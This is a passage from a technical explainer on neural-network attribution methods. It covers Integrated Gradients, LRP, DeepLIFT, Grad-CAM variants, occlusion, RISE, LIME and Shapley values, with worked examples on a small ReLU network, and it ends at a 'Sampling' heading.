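Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the function's derivatives. It therefore gives the same scores, 2/3 and 1/3, for the rewritten version of the small network. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backward through the layers, can give different scores for networks that compute the same function.

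Sundararajan and colleagues originally argued for uniqueness in two steps. They first claimed that only path methods, which collect gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy the first four axioms, relying on a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its users. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that also satisfies symmetry.

Both claims were wrong as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the economic theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall when a feature increases, so the theorem doesn't apply to networks. Without its assumptions, the four axioms also allow paths that double back, and some of these give a negative score to a feature that can only raise the output. Adding a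 fifth axiom, non-decreasing positivity, excludes them and leaves only paths on which each feature moves in one direction, and averages of such paths.

The second claim fails because symmetry applies only when the two features have equal values. Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas showed in 2021 that a path can be straight in those cases and bend in all others. In the small network the inputs are 2 and 1, so symmetry doesn't restrict the scores, even though swapping the inputs wouldn't change the function's output.

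Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved several corrected versions. In one of them, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality. In the small example, the output depends only on x1 + x2, so proportionality requires attributions of 2/3 and 1/3 for inputs of 2 and 1. They admit that proportionality looks more natural for dividing costs than for explaining a model.

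The uniqueness of Integrated Gradients is now a theorem, but it is a reason to prefer the method only if one accepts the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline, while the Shapley value assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective.

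### Choosing the baseline

The factor (xi − x'i) means that a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always gets an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero, however much the network relied on it. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels. One workaround is to average the results for a black and a white baseline.

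Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the network scores near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal, as with a black image or pure noise. Otherwise, an attacker could make a tiny change to a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions using it as the baseline would partly reflect the manipulated picture. For text, they use an all-zero vector in place of each word's vector. No real word has this vector, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Wang and colleagues note that zero often has a meaning of its own in tables, where an income of zero, for instance, is not the same as a missing income.

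Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients scores over many baselines, usually drawn from the training data, instead of using a single baseline. A black pixel can then get a nonzero score because most of the baselines aren't black at that spot. The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the baselines.

In the small network, the output is 1 all the way from the baseline (1, 0) to the input (2, 1), so both scores are zero. Averaging them with the scores from (0, 0) gives 1/3 and 1/6. These add up to 1/2, which is the output of 1 minus the average baseline output of 1/2. The explanation now compares the input with typical examples rather than with an empty one, which may or may not be what the user wants to know. For photographs, the points between baseline and input also look odd, like double exposures.

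Deng and colleagues write gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients as one formula, in which an average gradient is multiplied by the feature's distance from a baseline. The methods differ in the baseline they use and the inputs they average over.

### Choosing the path

Integrated Gradients maps of photographs are noisy too. According to Wang and colleagues, the model's output typically rises sharply early on the line and then levels off. There, individual pixels can still have large derivatives whose effects nearly cancel in the output, and these derivatives accumulate in the pixels' scores. A variant called Split Integrated Gradients stops once the output has made a chosen share of its total rise, so its scores add up to that share instead of the whole difference.

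*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) introduces Blur Integrated Gradients, a variant that starts from an extremely blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. The analyst doesn't have to pick a colour for the baseline, and a black pixel can get a score because blurring mixes it with its neighbours. However, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that the path emphasises high-contrast edges, so the map tends to trace the object's outline.

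*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the network's gradients to determine the path. At each step, the method moves only the pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives, for example the lowest 10%, towards their final values. This is meant to avoid regions where the gradient is large and erratic. (Sarpong and Commey's survey describes the selection rule backwards.) The method still satisfies completeness, but Sarpong and Commey note that it no longer satisfies symmetry.

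The spectral method of Kim and colleagues instead orders the path by the structure of the image. It uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between photograph and baseline into a sum of simple patterns. The path first adds the patterns that account for most of the difference, which usually contain the broad shapes, and adds the fine texture later. A setting controls how much the stages overlap, and with full overlap the path becomes the straight line again.

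As a side effect, the spectral path can change a pixel's brightness along the way even when the pixel matches the baseline. Take a two-by-two image with three white pixels (value 1) and one black pixel (value 0), and use a black baseline. The largest pattern alone gives the black pixel a brightness of about 0.45, and the second pattern brings it back to 0. The pixel can therefore get a score despite the black baseline. But its brightness has both risen and fallen, and non-decreasing positivity was meant to exclude paths that allow this. It is unclear how much this matters in practice.

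Kim and colleagues report better results than earlier path methods on several tests of faithfulness, but they acknowledge that their reasons for choosing the path don't guarantee a faithful explanation. The approach also seems specific to images, since in a small trial on text it came close to ordinary Integrated Gradients only when the overlap was large.

### What the methods cost

The number of gradients largely determines the cost.

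| Method | Forward and backward passes | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | 1 of each | |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 of each | Copies can run in parallel |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 of each, sometimes 1,000 | Points can run in parallel; checking the sum needs the baseline's output |
| Expected Gradients | 1 of each per sample | Each sample uses one random baseline and one random point on its line |
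| Blur Integrated Gradients | 1 of each per blur level | Also needs the blurred copies |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 1 of each per step | Steps for one input must run in sequence |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 200 of each in the 2026 tests | Also needs one decomposition per image |

Computing even 300 gradients takes far less computation than masking every pixel of a photograph in turn. Kim and colleagues measured 1.05 seconds per image for Integrated Gradients and 1.21 seconds for the spectral version, using 200 steps on a recent graphics processor. Guided Integrated Gradients computes about as many gradients as the straight-line method, but it can take longer because each step depends on the previous step's gradient.

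## How can a score be traced back through the layers?

Ordinary backpropagation passes through every hidden unit from the output to the input. Several explanation methods follow the same route but change the calculation at the units. Most of them need only one backward pass.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

The simplest of these methods change only the treatment of ReLUs. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus proposed deconvolution in 2013, and Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues proposed guided backpropagation a year later. Suppose a ReLU received the input z in the forward pass and now receives a signal s from the layers above in the backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues describe when each method passes s on and when it sets s to zero.

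| Method | Condition for passing the signal on |
|---|---|
| Gradient | z is positive |
| Deconvolution | s is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | z and s are both positive |

Dropping the negative signals gives much sharper pictures than the plain gradient, but it also discards evidence. In the small network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the hidden unit lowers the output, so the signal passed back to it is −1. At the input (0.2, 0.3) the unit is on, and the derivative with respect to each input is 1 because two minus signs cancel. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation set the −1 to zero before it is multiplied by the second −1, so both inputs get a score of zero, although changing either one would change the output.

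Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)). With x1 fixed at 3, raising x2 from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0. Both methods still give x2 a score of zero at every input.

Shrikumar and colleagues also found errors in the scores computed for a trained network. They inserted short DNA patterns, which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to, into random sequences and trained a network to report which patterns were present. For the output for GATA1 alone, guided backpropagation (multiplied by the input) gave positive scores to TAL1 patterns as well.

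Deng and colleagues cite a proof by Weili Nie and colleagues that deconvolution and guided backpropagation recover the input image instead of reflecting the network's decision. This fits the finding that randomising the network's weights barely changes guided backpropagation maps. A crisp outline of a bird in such a map is therefore poor evidence that the network relied on the bird.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

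Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back shares of the score instead of derivatives. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for neural networks and for an older kind of image classifier based on support vector machines. The output unit starts with relevance equal to its score. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, layer by layer, until the relevance reaches the input features.

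The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same in every layer:

f(x) = sum of R over the last hidden layer = ... = sum of R over the input features

Samek and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, in which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

Conservation alone doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation, as Bach and colleagues show with a linear model. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −1 to a score of 2. Dividing the score in proportion to the absolute values of their contributions gives them 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to 2, but the second feature appears to support a score that it lowered.

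#### The basic, epsilon and gamma rules

The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions. Let hi be the activation of unit i, or the value of a feature in the first layer. Unit i sends zij = hi · wij to unit j, which adds up everything it receives, including its bias, to get zj. The relevance that passes from j back to i is

Ri←j = (zij / zj) · Rj

and the relevance of unit i is the sum of what it gets from all the units it feeds. In the linear example, the two features now get 3 and −1. The bias counts towards zj but has no inputs of its own, so it keeps the fraction bj/zj of the relevance. Conservation is therefore exact only in networks without biases, unless one counts the biases' shares too.

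The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with a relevance of 1 receives 5 and −4.9, then zj is only 0.1, and the shares are 50 and −49. The epsilon rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

Ri←j = zij / (zj + ε · sign(zj)) · Rj

The added constant absorbs some relevance, so the shares add up to less than the relevance being divided. Bach and colleagues also offer the alpha-beta rule, which avoids this loss. It divides a fraction α of the relevance among the positive contributions and a fraction β among the negative ones, with α + β = 1.

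The gamma rule came later. It enlarges the positive weights before dividing:

Ri←j = hi · (wij + γ · wij⁺) / (sum of the same expression over all inputs to j, including the bias) · Rj

Here wij⁺ equals wij if the weight is positive and 0 if it isn't. Setting γ to 0 gives the basic rule, and a very large γ ignores negative weights almost entirely. A tutorial from TU Berlin writes the basic, epsilon and gamma rules as one formula with different settings. The rules give very different shares for the nearly cancelling contributions (with no bias and positive activations):

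| Rule | Share of the contribution 5 | Share of the contribution −4.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50 | −49 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 25 | −24.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 4.63 | −3.63 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2 and β = −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

#### Why different layers get different rules

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019), an overview of the method, discusses how to choose a rule for each layer. The main reason to vary the rules is to reduce noise. Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself. The basic rule is closely tied to the gradient, so its results fluctuate too if it is used in every layer.

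Samek and colleagues recommend the gamma rule for the lower convolutional layers, because favouring positive contributions makes it more robust there. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of a software package, also lists it for lower layers, with a default γ of 0.25. The basic and epsilon rules suit other layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* also varies the rule by layer to explain classifications of tissue images. It uses the epsilon rule (ε = 1) in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

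With mixed rules, LRP tends to assign relevance to whole parts of an object instead of scattered pixels. Samek and colleagues measured this by compressing VGG-16 heatmaps. The LRP maps averaged 1,828 bytes and the Integrated Gradients maps 5,795. A smaller file suggests that a map is easier to read, but doesn't show that the relevance is in the right places. The analyst's choice of rules also partly determines how smooth the map looks.

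#### When LRP is gradient times input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input. To see why, write the relevance of each unit as its activation times some factor, Rj = hj · cj. The basic rule then becomes

Ri = hi · [sum over j of wij · (hj / zj) · cj]

For a ReLU, hj/zj is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so the expression in brackets is an ordinary backpropagation step. The factor is 1 at the output because the output's relevance is its own score. At the input, the factor equals the derivative, so Ri = xi · ∂f/∂xi.

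The equivalence holds if ReLUs are the only nonlinear functions, every layer uses the basic rule (or the epsilon rule with a negligible epsilon), and the biases keep their shares of the score. The gamma and alpha-beta rules break the equivalence, which is much of their appeal.

Other activation functions also break it, because the rule then replaces each derivative with the ratio of the unit's output to its input, as Ancona and colleagues show. For the tanh function, which flattens out at 1, the ratio at z = 2 is 0.48 while the derivative is 0.07, so a saturated unit can still pass relevance on. For the sigmoid function, which returns 0.5 at z = 0, the ratio at z = 0.01 is about 50 while the derivative is 0.25. In their experiments with sigmoid units, LRP concentrated the relevance on a few features and produced no meaningful maps.

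#### The small network

Because of this equivalence, LRP fails on the small network in the same way as gradient times input. At (2, 1), the hidden unit is off. The output unit adds −1 · 0 to its bias of 1, so the whole score of 1 comes from the bias. The hidden unit's share is 0/1 = 0 and the bias's share is 1/1 = 1, so both inputs get zero. The epsilon and gamma rules can't help, because they only rescale the hidden unit's contribution, which is zero.

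Bach and colleagues suggest that a bias's share can be redistributed to the unit's inputs if necessary. The hidden unit then gets the full relevance of 1. The inputs x1 and x2 contributed −2 and −1 to its total of −2, and its bias contributed 1, so their shares are 1, 1/2 and −1/2 respectively. Splitting the bias's share equally between the inputs leaves x1 with 3/4 and x2 with 1/4. The scores now add up to 1, but nothing about the network requires an equal split.

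#### Speed and architecture

LRP is fast. In the comparison by Samek and colleagues, it produced 204 explanations per second for VGG-16, while Integrated Gradients with 25 gradient evaluations produced 5.8. But LRP needs a suitable rule for every type of layer, and newer designs need new rules, such as those for attention in *AttnLRP* (2024).

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids the problem with inactive units by comparing each unit's activation on the actual input with its activation on a baseline input, called the reference. The analyst runs the network once on each input and records the difference Δ for every unit. A unit that is inactive on the actual input may be active on the reference, so Δ can be large even where the gradient is zero.

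The backward pass uses multipliers in place of derivatives. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that caused it. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. For a ReLU or another function of a single input, the Rescale rule uses the ratio

m = Δ(output of the function) / Δ(input of the function)

The multipliers combine along paths as derivatives do in the chain rule. The score of feature i is its total multiplier times (xi − x'i).

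For the small network with the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), the calculation is short.

1. The input to the ReLU goes from 1 to −2, a difference of −3.
2. The output of the ReLU goes from 1 to 0, a difference of −1.
3. The multiplier of the ReLU is therefore (−1)/(−3) = 1/3, where the derivative at (2, 1) is 0.
4. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each feature's total multiplier is (−1) · 1/3 · (−1) = 1/3.
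5. The scores are 2 · 1/3 = 2/3 for x1 and 1 · 1/3 = 1/3 for x2.

These are the scores that Integrated Gradients gave, and they took one backward pass.

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in its scores. For example, with ReLU(x − 10) and a reference of zero, gradient times input is 0 until x passes 10, then jumps to 10.001 at x = 10.001, where the output is only 0.001. DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.001 at that point.

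#### When it agrees with Integrated Gradients

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients match on the small network because they agree exactly whenever a network has a single layer of ReLUs between weighted sums. As the input moves along the straight line from the baseline, the input to each of these ReLUs changes at a constant rate. The ReLU's average derivative over the line is then its total change in output divided by its total change in input, which is the Rescale multiplier. The two methods also agree in deeper ReLU networks if there are no biases and the baseline is zero. In that case, LRP's basic rule and gradient times input give the same scores as well.

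In other deep networks, DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes of successive layers, while Integrated Gradients averages the product of the slopes. The two can differ, which is why DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that give the same output for every input:

- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns the two inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second, where an inner ReLU has a slope of 2/3. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as independent of the implementation, but this example contradicts that.

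Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates Integrated Gradients well, especially for simple models. But DeepLIFT fails in networks that multiply activations together, as some recurrent networks do. In their example ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), the output is 3 at (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline. DeepLIFT's multipliers give each feature a score of 3, for a total of 6, while Integrated Gradients gives 2.25 and 0.75, which sum to the correct total of 3.

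#### Contributions that cancel

Shrikumar and colleagues noticed that the Rescale rule can miss the contribution of a feature whose effect depends on another feature. The function min(x1, x2) equals x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), and at (1, 3) the rule assigns the whole output to x1. Their RevealCancel rule treats the positive and negative contributions to a ReLU separately. It computes the effect of the positive contributions with and without the negative ones, averages the two results, and does the same for the negative contributions. Each feature then gets 1/2, its Shapley value. The small network's attributions stay at 2/3 and 1/3 because both inputs push the hidden unit in the same direction.

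They tested the rules on handwritten digits by erasing up to 20% of an image's pixels to turn, say, an 8 into a 3. Choosing the pixels with RevealCancel shifted the network's scores furthest towards the new digit. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so saturation was probably rare in that network. In the DNA experiment, using RevealCancel in every layer added noise. The best version kept the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and used RevealCancel only in the fully connected one.

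#### The reference

DeepLIFT depends on its reference as much as Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues used a blank image for digits and the average frequencies of the four DNA letters for sequences. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) adds that users can choose a reference image with a particular property to learn what sets the input apart from it.

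*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) still uses DeepLIFT's Rescale rule unchanged for detecting attacks on computer networks, but replaces the all-zero reference with an observed record. Some of its data are discrete, so a point halfway between two inputs may make no sense. DeepLIFT suits such data because it runs the network only on the input and the reference, whereas Integrated Gradients also runs it on points between them.

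### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Class activation methods trace a score back only to the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, not to the pixels, so they produce a coarse heatmap of regions.

Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced the original class activation map, or CAM, in 2015. It requires a network that averages each feature map to a single number and then computes the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, one can apply the weights before averaging:

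M(cell) = w1 · A1(cell) + w2 · A2(cell) + ...

Here Ak is the k-th feature map and wk is its weight for the class. The average of M over all cells, plus the bias, exactly equals the class score. However, many networks lack this structure, and adding it usually requires retraining.

Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, extends the idea to other convolutional networks. It takes the following steps.

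1. Run the network and keep the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of every map.
3. Average the derivatives over the cells of each map to get one weight αk per map.
4. Add up the maps with these weights, and replace negative sums with zero: L(cell) = ReLU(α1 · A1(cell) + α2 · A2(cell) + ...).
5. Enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image and draw it as a heatmap.

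The ReLU keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class, so the map can't show evidence against it and its values don't add up to the score. Enlarging the map can also make it look more precise than it is. If the grid is 7 by 7 and the image is 224 by 224 pixels, each cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels, and interpolation only smooths the borders between blocks. A unit in a late layer can respond to pixels well outside its block.

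#### A case with two feature maps

Suppose the last convolutional layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, and the class score is a weighted sum of all eight activations with no bias. The derivative of the score with respect to each activation is then that activation's weight.

| Cell | Map 1 | Derivative | Map 2 | Derivative | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
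| Top right | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The derivatives for map 1 average (4 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1, and those for map 2 average (0 − 1 − 3 + 0)/4 = −1. Grad-CAM therefore subtracts map 2 from map 1 and sets the negative result at the top right to zero.

The brightest cell is at the bottom right, but both derivatives there are zero, and changing that cell's activations to any other values would not affect the score. Grad-CAM highlights the cell because map 1 is useful at the top left and happens to be most active at the bottom right.

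#### HiResCAM and other variants

This is the argument behind HiResCAM, a variant that skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own derivative and adds up the maps. In the example, the top left gets 1 · 4 = 4, the top right gets 2 · (−1) = −2, and the other cells get zero. These add up to the score of 2. Sarpong and Commey note that the drawback is a less smooth map.

The objection doesn't apply to networks that average their last feature maps before a final weighted sum, as CAM requires. In these networks the derivative is the same in every cell of a map, so averaging it loses nothing. The problem arises when later layers treat positions differently, as the fully connected layers of VGG-16 do. HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to a hidden layer, so its scores add up exactly only if nothing but weighted sums follows that layer. Later ReLUs can bring back saturation.

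Sarpong and Commey describe several other variants, most of which change how the feature maps are weighted.

| Variant | How it weights the feature maps |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | Averages derivatives with more emphasis on positive ones, to capture several objects of the same class |
| Score-CAM | Masks the input with each map in turn and uses the resulting class score |
| Ablation-CAM | Sets each map to zero and uses the relative drop in the class score |
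| Eigen-CAM | Uses the main pattern of variation in the maps, without reference to any class |
| LayerCAM | Weights each cell separately and combines several layers for finer detail |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM avoid gradients, but they need a forward pass for every feature map, so a layer with 512 maps takes 512 passes. They also use one weight per map, which Ablation-CAM sets to the relative drop in the score when that map is set to zero. In the example, removing map 1 lowers the score from 2 to −2, giving a weight of 2, and removing map 2 raises it from 2 to 4, giving a weight of −1. The unused bottom-right cell then gets 2 · 3 − 1 · 1 = 5, again the highest value.

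Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail. The picture is sharper, but as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, it also has the flaws that come from discarding negative signals during guided backpropagation.

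## What can be learned by changing the input and watching the output?

Perturbation methods change parts of the input, run the network again and compare the outputs. Most are model-agnostic. Their results depend on which parts the analyst changes together and on what replaces those parts.

### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel, so strong activation in a region is weak evidence that the prediction depends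 on it.

The occlusion score of a feature is the drop in the output when a baseline value replaces it:

ai = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to x'i)

This score fails on the small network f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (2, 1) the output is 1. It stays at 1 after removing x1, which gives (0, 1), or x2, which gives (2, 0), because either input alone is enough to produce that output. Both inputs therefore score zero, although removing both lowers the output to 0.

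Occlusion can also give too much credit. The function min(x1, x2) returns 1 at (1, 3), and setting either input to 0 lowers the output to 0. Each input then scores 1, so the scores add up to 2 even though the original output was only 1. A larger square that covers several features at once can reveal their joint effect, but it doesn't divide the effect among them.

### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered many regions at the same time. Their method draws a 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones at random, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random number of pixels and multiplies the image by it. The network then scores the masked image. After thousands of masks, each pixel gets the average score of the images that kept it:

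RISE score of pixel i = average of f(masked image) over the masks that keep i

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that this description is exact only for masks of zeros and ones. The enlarged masks also contain values in between, which dim a pixel without removing it.

The masks use a coarse grid because switching pixels off independently could produce speckled images that change the network's output for no meaningful reason, and would create far too many possible masks to sample well. Even the 7-by-7 grid allows about 560 trillion masks, so the maps contain some sampling noise.

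In one example, a network classified a photograph of several sheep partly as "cow". The RISE map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, though they didn't check this.

The small network has four masks: keep both inputs, keep x1, keep x2, or keep neither. The outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The output averages 1 over the two masks that keep x1 and over the two that keep x2, so both inputs score 1. But a third input that the network ignored would score 3/4, the average output over all masks. RISE scores are therefore meaningful only in comparison with one another. Subtracting the average output over the masks that remove an input fixes this. x1 and x2 then each score 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and the ignored input scores zero.

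Deng and colleagues express occlusion, RISE and Shapley values with one formula, a weighted average of the changes in output when feature i joins a set S of other features. Occlusion puts all the weight on the set that contains every other feature, so it misses the effect of either input in the small network.

### Optimised masks

Instead of sampling masks, one can search for the most informative one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest deletion that makes the network stop recognising an object. Each pixel gets a mask value from 0 (deleted) to 1 (kept), and the search minimises

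λ · (total amount deleted) + (class probability of the masked image)

A larger λ increases the penalty for deletion and so favours smaller regions. The search uses gradient descent, so this method, unlike RISE, needs derivatives of the network.

They also describe the opposite search, for the smallest region that preserves the score. The two searches can give different results. In the small network, keeping one input unchanged is enough to preserve the output of 1, but reducing the output to 0 requires deleting both inputs.

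Without further restrictions, the search tended to find masks that confused the network. For a photograph of a cup, the mask formed swirls along the rim. For a photograph of a pole, it added sharp marks to the sky and left the pole in place. Fong and Vedaldi discouraged such masks by optimising a coarse 28-by-28 mask, penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring cells, and shifting the mask slightly at random during the search. They mostly blurred regions to delete them, because replacing them with a constant colour or noise creates sharper contrasts.

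An optimised mask implies a prediction that anyone can test by editing the image. In an image of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper. Covering that area raised the network's probability for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while covering the area identified by the optimised mask lowered it substantially.

The weight λ is awkward to set because it trades area against probability. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this by fixing the area and searching for the mask of that size that gives the highest score. The analyst then picks the smallest area that reaches a chosen score.

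### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple surrogate model to the network's behaviour near one input.

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. For text, the units are words.
2. Draw random masks z, with a 1 for each unit that stays and a 0 for each unit that goes.
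3. For each mask, grey out the removed superpixels and run the network on the result.
4. Give each masked image a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²). The analyst chooses the width σ.
5. Select a limited number of units, for example ten, and fit a linear model g(z) = c + b1z1 + b2z2 + ... to the network's outputs by weighted least squares.

The coefficients b are the explanation. The fit minimises the sum, over all sampled masks, of

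weight · (network output − g(z))²

For the small network with all four masks weighted equally, each coefficient is the average output with the unit present minus the average with it absent, which is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for both inputs. The constant c is 1/4. No linear model fits all four outputs, and this surrogate predicts 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.25 for the original input, where the network returns 1.

The coefficients also depend on the weights. If the original gets weight 1, each mask with one input missing gets 1/2, and the empty mask gets 1/4, the coefficients fall to 1/3 each. As the weight of the empty mask approaches zero, so do the coefficients, and LIME's result approaches that of occlusion. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the distance function and kernel width that determine these weights by judgement, and no theorem establishes one setting as correct.

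#### Why two runs can differ

LIME uses only a sample of the possible masks, and a different sample can give different coefficients. If a run on the small network drew every mask except "keep x2 only", the fit would be perfect with coefficients of 1 and 0. If it missed "keep x1 only" instead, the coefficients would be 0 and 1. Fifty superpixels allow about 10^15 masks, and a run might sample 5,000 of them. Selecting units adds to the instability, because a small change in the sample can swap one unit for another.

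Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of the distance weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Later variants such as OptiLIME, S-LIME and BayLIME are designed to stabilise the results. Running LIME several times with different random seeds is a simple check, but agreement between runs shows only that the sample was large enough.

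#### What the surrogate can miss

The choice of units limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Colour tone is a property of the whole image, so the presence or absence of individual superpixels cannot explain the label. A linear surrogate also fits poorly if the network is strongly nonlinear near the input. The analyst can measure how well the surrogate fits the sampled outputs and report this with the coefficients.

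LIME has exposed real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a support vector machine that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Shapley values

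Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. According to *shapr* (2025), a description of a software package, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko first used it to explain model predictions in 2010. The features play the part of the members, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is its average contribution over all d! orders in which the d features could arrive:

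φi = average over all orders of [v(features before i, together with i) − v(features before i)]

For the small network with a baseline of (0, 0), v is 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set. If x1 is added first, it contributes 1 − 0 = 1 and x2 then contributes 1 − 1 = 0. In the other order the contributions swap, so each input averages 1/2, as mentioned earlier.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry when these axioms apply to v instead of the network's function f. Symmetry then requires two features to get equal values if they always change v by the same amount.

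Integrated Gradients satisfies the versions of the axioms for f, yet it gives 2/3 and 1/3. The results differ because v depends only on which features are present. The inputs 2 and 1 are interchangeable in v, since either one brings the output to 1. The axioms also take v as given, so they don't determine how to define it for a neural network.

#### SHAP and KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), now the best-known version of Shapley values for machine learning. They proved that, among explanations with the linear form used by LIME, only Shapley values satisfy three properties. First, the explanation must reproduce the model's output for the input. Second, missing features must get a value of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to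 every set of other features, that feature's value must not fall, a property called consistency.

KernelSHAP finds Shapley values with a regression like LIME's, but the theorem fixes the weights. A mask that keeps s of d features gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of masks of that size. With ten features, a mask that keeps one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has 0.0014, which is 70 times less. Masks that keep a single feature show its effect alone, and masks that drop a single feature show its effect when everything else is there. LIME's weights, by contrast, favour only masks close to the original.

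The formula gives infinite weight to the empty mask and the full mask, so the surrogate must match the network's output exactly on both. In the small network, that means c = 0 and b1 + b2 = 1. The other two masks both have output 1 and equal weights, so the best fit is b1 = b2 = 1/2. This surrogate predicts 1 for the original input, while the equally weighted fit predicts 1.25.

#### Sampling

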